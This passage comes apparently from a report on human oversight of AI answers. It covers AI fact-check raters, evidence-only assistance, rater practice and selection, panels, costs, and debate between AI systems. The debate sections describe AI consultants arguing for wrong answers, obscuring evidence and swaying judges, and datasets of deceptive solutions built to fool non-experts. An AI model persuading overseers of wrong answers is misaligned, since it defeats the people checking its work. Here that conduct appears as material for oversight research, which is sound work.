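Jain and colleagues built an AI rater from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations from the results, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

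They tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI rater judged 87.7% of them correctly. The 475 people who judged the same sentences without assistance were right 75.1% of the time on average. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6% according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix, both below the AI's accuracy.

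The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

Routing makes ordinary human judgment useful by confining it to cases where the AI is often wrong. To do better than simply deferring to an AI that is right 87.7% of the time, raters have to reject its wrong verdicts at more than seven times the rate at which they reject its right ones. On the 280 doubtful sentences, a ratio of just over 1.5 is enough.

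The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and does not protect against confident mistakes. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

### Showing raters the evidence without the verdict

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences. They divided new sessions among ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the groups.

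| What raters saw | All doubtful sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | – | – |

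(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict usually followed them, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Also showing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem, even though its confidence was fairly low on all these sentences. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

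The improvement with quotations was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it needs some caution because the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong almost one time in five. The harm from showing the verdict with the reasoning was much clearer (p < 0.001).

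Evidence-only assistance does much of what a fact-checker does. It separates the claims, searches outside the original text, and picks out the useful results. The last step may be the most valuable, since raters gained almost nothing from search results without selected quotations, although the difference between raters with and without the quotations was not statistically significant. By selecting results, the AI was in effect supplying click restraint, a skill that a course would otherwise have to teach.

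The rater still has to decide whether a page is trustworthy and whether the quotation addresses the claim. A short quotation can leave out a qualification in the next paragraph. In the earlier honey example, an assistant might quote a review's finding that honey reduces coughing and omit the ages of the children. A trained rater would be more likely to open the page and check. Training for raters who have this kind of tool could therefore focus less on searching and more on judging sources and reading them in context.

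In a further round, 264 people judged doubtful sentences using the AI's quotations. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's confident ones raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The researchers had opened this round to everybody, so many of these people could have taken part in earlier rounds, and the improvement may have come partly from experience.

### What practice did without a course

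Raters seem to have improved a great deal with experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters for a third round, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the doubtful sentences they reached 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round. This improvement was about as large as the one the AI's quotations gave less experienced raters.

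The quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that helps beginners can evidently become useless or harmful as they improve.

Practice may not explain the whole gain. The study had no comparison group without practice, and weaker raters may have left the pool. Raters may also have worked more slowly. The groups in the third round averaged 13 sentences an hour, compared with about 25 in the first, although three of the four groups had AI material to read. Some raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other Google teams.

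Still, a gain of seven or eight points suggests that raters can become much better at this job. It also suggests that training and evidence-only assistance may overlap. If both mainly help people find good evidence, combining them should produce a smaller gain than the sum of their separate effects. Raters may also improve considerably just by doing the work, so a course would have to improve them more than practice alone.

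Paying raters for accuracy helped less than practice did. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct. Unassisted accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance. On sentences where the AI was wrong, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not stop raters from following wrong AI verdicts when they could see them.

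### Debate between AI systems

An AI can also help by criticising an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But Jain and colleagues note that people who used CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for errors in other models' work, did no better than CriticGPT alone.

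Debate, the main example in Irving and Askell's essay, adds a second AI system to argue the opposite side. Unlike fact-checkers' methods, debate could in principle work on questions whose answers nobody has published, because the judge relies on each debater to point out the other's mistakes.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read in full but the judges could not. For comparison, other judges worked with a single consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

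| Who argued | Judges correct after a debate | Judges correct after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI systems | 78% | 80% |

Debate helped when the debaters were people, but not when they were the AI systems of 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that many judges went wrong in the human consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can point to that evidence, just as a search tool can show the judge evidence that the original answer left out.

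Later experiments with AI debaters support this account. Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2024, with a text hidden from the judge, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach the truth. Judges who heard from a single consultant instead became less accurate as the consultant became stronger. But when Kenton and colleagues tested debates without a hidden text, AI judges did not consistently do better than when they answered the questions directly.

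In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to fact-checking. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated each claim for three rounds, and the judges could ask them questions.

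Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI consultant, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultant sessions and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges gained seven points from debate and five from the consultant, and their final scores under the two methods did not differ significantly.

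The results for the consultant also show how hard it is to resist a single persuasive AI. The published figures imply that judges rejected about 37% of the consultant's wrong positions and 16% of its right ones. That ratio of 2.3 is close to the 2.1 for people who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' study of confirmation bias. Judges with a ratio of 2.3 would not improve on a model that is right 75% of the time.

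*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, is less encouraging than its title suggests. It reports several experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a consultancy.

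The debate judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so changing their answers at random would also have raised their average. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few for a final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Debate did not reliably help AI judges either. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

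A consultant who is wrong half the time is also easy to beat. Real models are right much more often, and developers want to know whether debate improves on simply seeing the model's preferred answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method with human judges had improved on a modern frontier model's own answers. Their participants caught more of GPT-3.5's errors after reading arguments for both sides, but still did not outperform the model overall. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw opposing AI outputs had the lowest average accuracy of any group. The outputs were long, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better version might help more.

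Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

Nobody seems to have tested debate with judges trained in fact-checkers' methods. Such judges might be harder to fool with a selective quotation, particularly if they could open the debaters' sources. They would have less advantage on questions that only reasoning can settle.

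### Choosing better raters

Some people are much better at this work than others, though short records can be misleading. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the top two judges got all 36 of their combined verdicts right, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If the top two judged 18 debates each, a judge with the average accuracy of 84% would have about a 1 in 23 chance of getting all 18 right. A study with many judges would produce a few perfect records by luck.

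Ten people researched Recchia and colleagues' 48 questions without seeing an AI's answer, and their scores are a better guide to what selection might achieve. Two of them outscored everyone who had seen an AI's answer. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 percentage points, compared with the roughly six that luck alone would produce on a test of that length, so much of the variation probably reflected real differences between people.

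Suppose a developer gave applicants such a test and hired the better half. If scores follow a bell curve, that half would average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or nearly ten points here. Some of them would have scored well by luck, so their advantage on new questions would shrink to about seven points. That is more than twice the three points a course might add in the earlier example, though the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten people.

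The test would have to come before applicants saw any AI answers. Among the 106 participants who did see them, scores had a standard deviation of only four to six points, no more than luck would produce, so a test under those conditions would probably select applicants for luck.

General reasoning tests are a poor substitute for a trial of the work itself. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with the ability to judge logical arguments. Two other reasoning tests did not predict accuracy.

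Selecting overseers by their attitude to AI may also help, but it involves a trade-off. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which annotators checked AI-generated labels in tables of emissions data. People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate overall because they left fewer errors in place, but they also changed more labels that were correct. With a more accurate AI, the same people might introduce more errors than they correct.

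Planted errors could help a developer find raters who accept whatever they see. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), researchers asked people to review earlier ratings of machine translations and secretly added false error marks. Reviewers removed most of the false marks on average, but a minority frequently left them in. A developer could give those people more training or different work.

Selection works best when there are plenty of applicants. A developer that needs thousands of raters in a less common language may have to accept most of those who apply, and would then have more reason to train them.

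### Several untrained people instead of one trained one

A developer could also average the verdicts of several raters, accepting that individual raters make mistakes. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 368 news articles. Untrained Americans rated how misleading each article was on a seven-point scale. One group only read the articles, another had to search for evidence and submit the best link, and the third read links that the searchers had found. Each article received up to 54 ratings from each group.

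Four journalists researched and rated the same articles. The researchers then worked out how many lay raters it took to predict another journalist's rating as well as one, two or three journalists could.

| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Read links others had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one lay rater and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
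| To match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| To match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

About 15 people who searched were therefore as good as three journalists, without any training in how to search. (The journalists agreed with one another only moderately, with a correlation of 0.65, so this is a lower standard than it may sound.)

Aslett and colleagues, by contrast, found that searching made individuals more likely to believe false articles. The studies measured different things, since a panel can match journalists better across a whole set of articles and still accept more of the false ones. Resnick and colleagues' searchers may also have been unusually careful, because only 622 of the 2,185 people assigned to search passed the qualification, compared with 623 of the 1,530 assigned only to read.

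Averaging raters' judgments cannot remove the mistakes they share. People who read the same links agreed more with one another than people who searched for themselves did, but large panels drawn from the first group matched the journalists less well. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led people to make the same mistakes.

The same thing could happen if an AI tool shows every rater the same quotations. In Jain and colleagues' study, individuals with AI quotations judged 75.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, and majority voting raised this to 84.5%. Five people of that accuracy whose errors were unrelated would have reached about 90%, so the raters evidently shared some errors. Letting some members of each panel search for themselves might reduce this problem.

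Panels may also improve debate. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward. Collecting separate verdicts would be simpler for a developer and at least as accurate.

A course might also correct some of the mistakes that raters share, which adding more untrained people to a panel cannot do.

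### The example of forecasting

The Good Judgment Project is the closest precedent for improving judgment with a short course. Its brief training in probability helped ordinary forecasters for a year or two. The project also used teamwork and its superforecasters, so training, selection and group judgment can all be useful in the same programme.

Forecasters eventually find out whether the event they predicted happened, so they can see which of their habits led to mistakes. Raters often don't get this feedback, and would need items with known answers to get something similar. The training also taught a different skill, because forecasters learn to put a sensible probability on something nobody can look up yet, while fact-checkers learn to find what somebody has already established.

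Training in probability could still complement fact-checking. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges gave the correct verdict 61.3% of the time after a debate, and 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. If raters could learn to report their confidence accurately, a developer could send the doubtful cases to somebody else, as Jain and colleagues did with the AI's doubtful verdicts.

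### Time and cost

The studies used different tasks, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable, but they show roughly what each option demands.

| Option | Time or pay for each item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One unassisted rater (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 minutes | 75% correct |
| One rater with AI quotations (Jain and colleagues) | About 4 minutes | 73% correct on doubtful sentences, compared with 67% unassisted |
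| One judge of an AI debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 11 minutes | 70% correct, compared with 63% before the debate |
| One person researching an AI's answer (Recchia and colleagues) | 20 minutes and at least $17.50 | 74% correct, compared with 75% for accepting every answer |
| Four lay raters who search (Resnick and colleagues) | $4 in total | About as good as one journalist |

Resnick and colleagues paid raters $1 per rating with research and 50 cents without. They estimate that matching one journalist would cost $4 with research and $5.50 without it, for 11 raters. By the figures in the earlier table, eight raters would be enough without research, which would also cost $4. In that case, research is the better value only when the developer wants more reliability than one journalist provides.

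Training takes a fixed amount of time, so the time it adds per sentence falls as a rater judges more sentences. Five hours of lessons spread over 1,000 sentences add 18 seconds to each, while a second rater adds almost two and a half minutes. Once a rater has judged more than about 125 sentences, training has taken less time than having a second rater judge them all. This advantage disappears if trained raters take twice as long over every sentence because they search more thoroughly.

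Experts are not always a practical alternative. For one of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, clinicians evaluated AI answers to difficult medical questions. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and the answers they chose matched the official ones only a little more than half the time. Many of these questions were so hard that even the official answer might have been wrong.

### A trial that would compare them

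Researchers could test training and evidence-only assistance together by randomly assigning raters to four groups. One would receive training, one AI-selected quotations, one both, and one neither. All four would judge the same answers from a current model, with the same pay and time limits.

Raters who don't take the course should spend the same number of hours on ordinary rating work. Jain and colleagues' raters seem to have improved with practice, so comparing trained raters with beginners would count gains from practice as gains from the course. For the same reason, the untrained raters should get known-answer feedback if the trained ones do, unless the researchers want to test that feedback as part of the course.

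The number of people depends on how much raters differ and how small a gain the researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gain)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of the chosen size. Recchia and colleagues' participants who saw an AI's answer and its research questions had a standard deviation of 0.06. Detecting a gain of three percentage points would therefore require 2 × 7.84 × 0.06² ÷ 0.03², or about 63 people per group and 252 in the whole trial.

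If raters' scores varied as much as those of the ten people who worked without AI answers (a standard deviation of 0.12), each group would need about 251 people. Testing whether training and assistance overlap also takes more people. Even with the smaller standard deviation, each group would need about 126 people to detect a three-point difference between the effect of training with the AI's quotations and its effect without them.

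The researchers should score right and wrong answers separately to tell whether raters are discerning or merely suspicious, although this makes the scores less precise. If each person judged 96 answers, 24 of them wrong, scores on the wrong answers would have a standard deviation of about ten points from luck alone. With 63 people per group, the trial could then reliably detect only a difference of five points or more in the share of errors that raters caught. Longer tests would help, as would testing everyone before the course and measuring improvement.

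With almost no extra effort, researchers could use the same data to measure how well selection and panels work, so only debate would need additional groups. For selection, they could pick the people who scored highest before the course and see how they scored after it. For panels, they could combine the verdicts of randomly chosen raters, as Resnick and colleagues did, and find out how many untrained people it takes to match one trained person.

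Such a trial needs answers whose errors experts have already identified. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets:

| Dataset | Material | How the errors got there |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | An AI inserted errors, and the researchers reviewed them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions, 222 of them with reliable answers | GPT-4 made them, and two clinicians evaluated each answer |
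| CELS | 452 AI-written arguments on law, surgery and Lojban | AI models made them while arguing for each side, and experts marked individual sentences |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | An AI drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into about half of the programs, and two programmers checked each one |

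The datasets record whether an answer is wrong and what the error is, so researchers could ask raters to explain each rejection. A rater who was merely suspicious might reject many flawed answers but would rarely identify the actual mistake.

Most of this material requires expert reasoning, so a trial should also include ordinary factual claims, like those in Jain and colleagues' study or *NewsBench*, that a rater can check in a few minutes. The surgical arguments in CELS fall in between. Both medical reviewers considered 598 of the 2,383 sentences flawed, and neither found a problem in 1,306.

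GPQA Diamond Plus would be the hardest test. Its experts wrote solutions intended to fool non-experts, even those with time to search the internet for formulas and definitions. If trained raters did well on the ordinary claims but no better than anyone else on these solutions, they would have learned to look things up but would still be vulnerable to a persuasive argument about something they did not understand.
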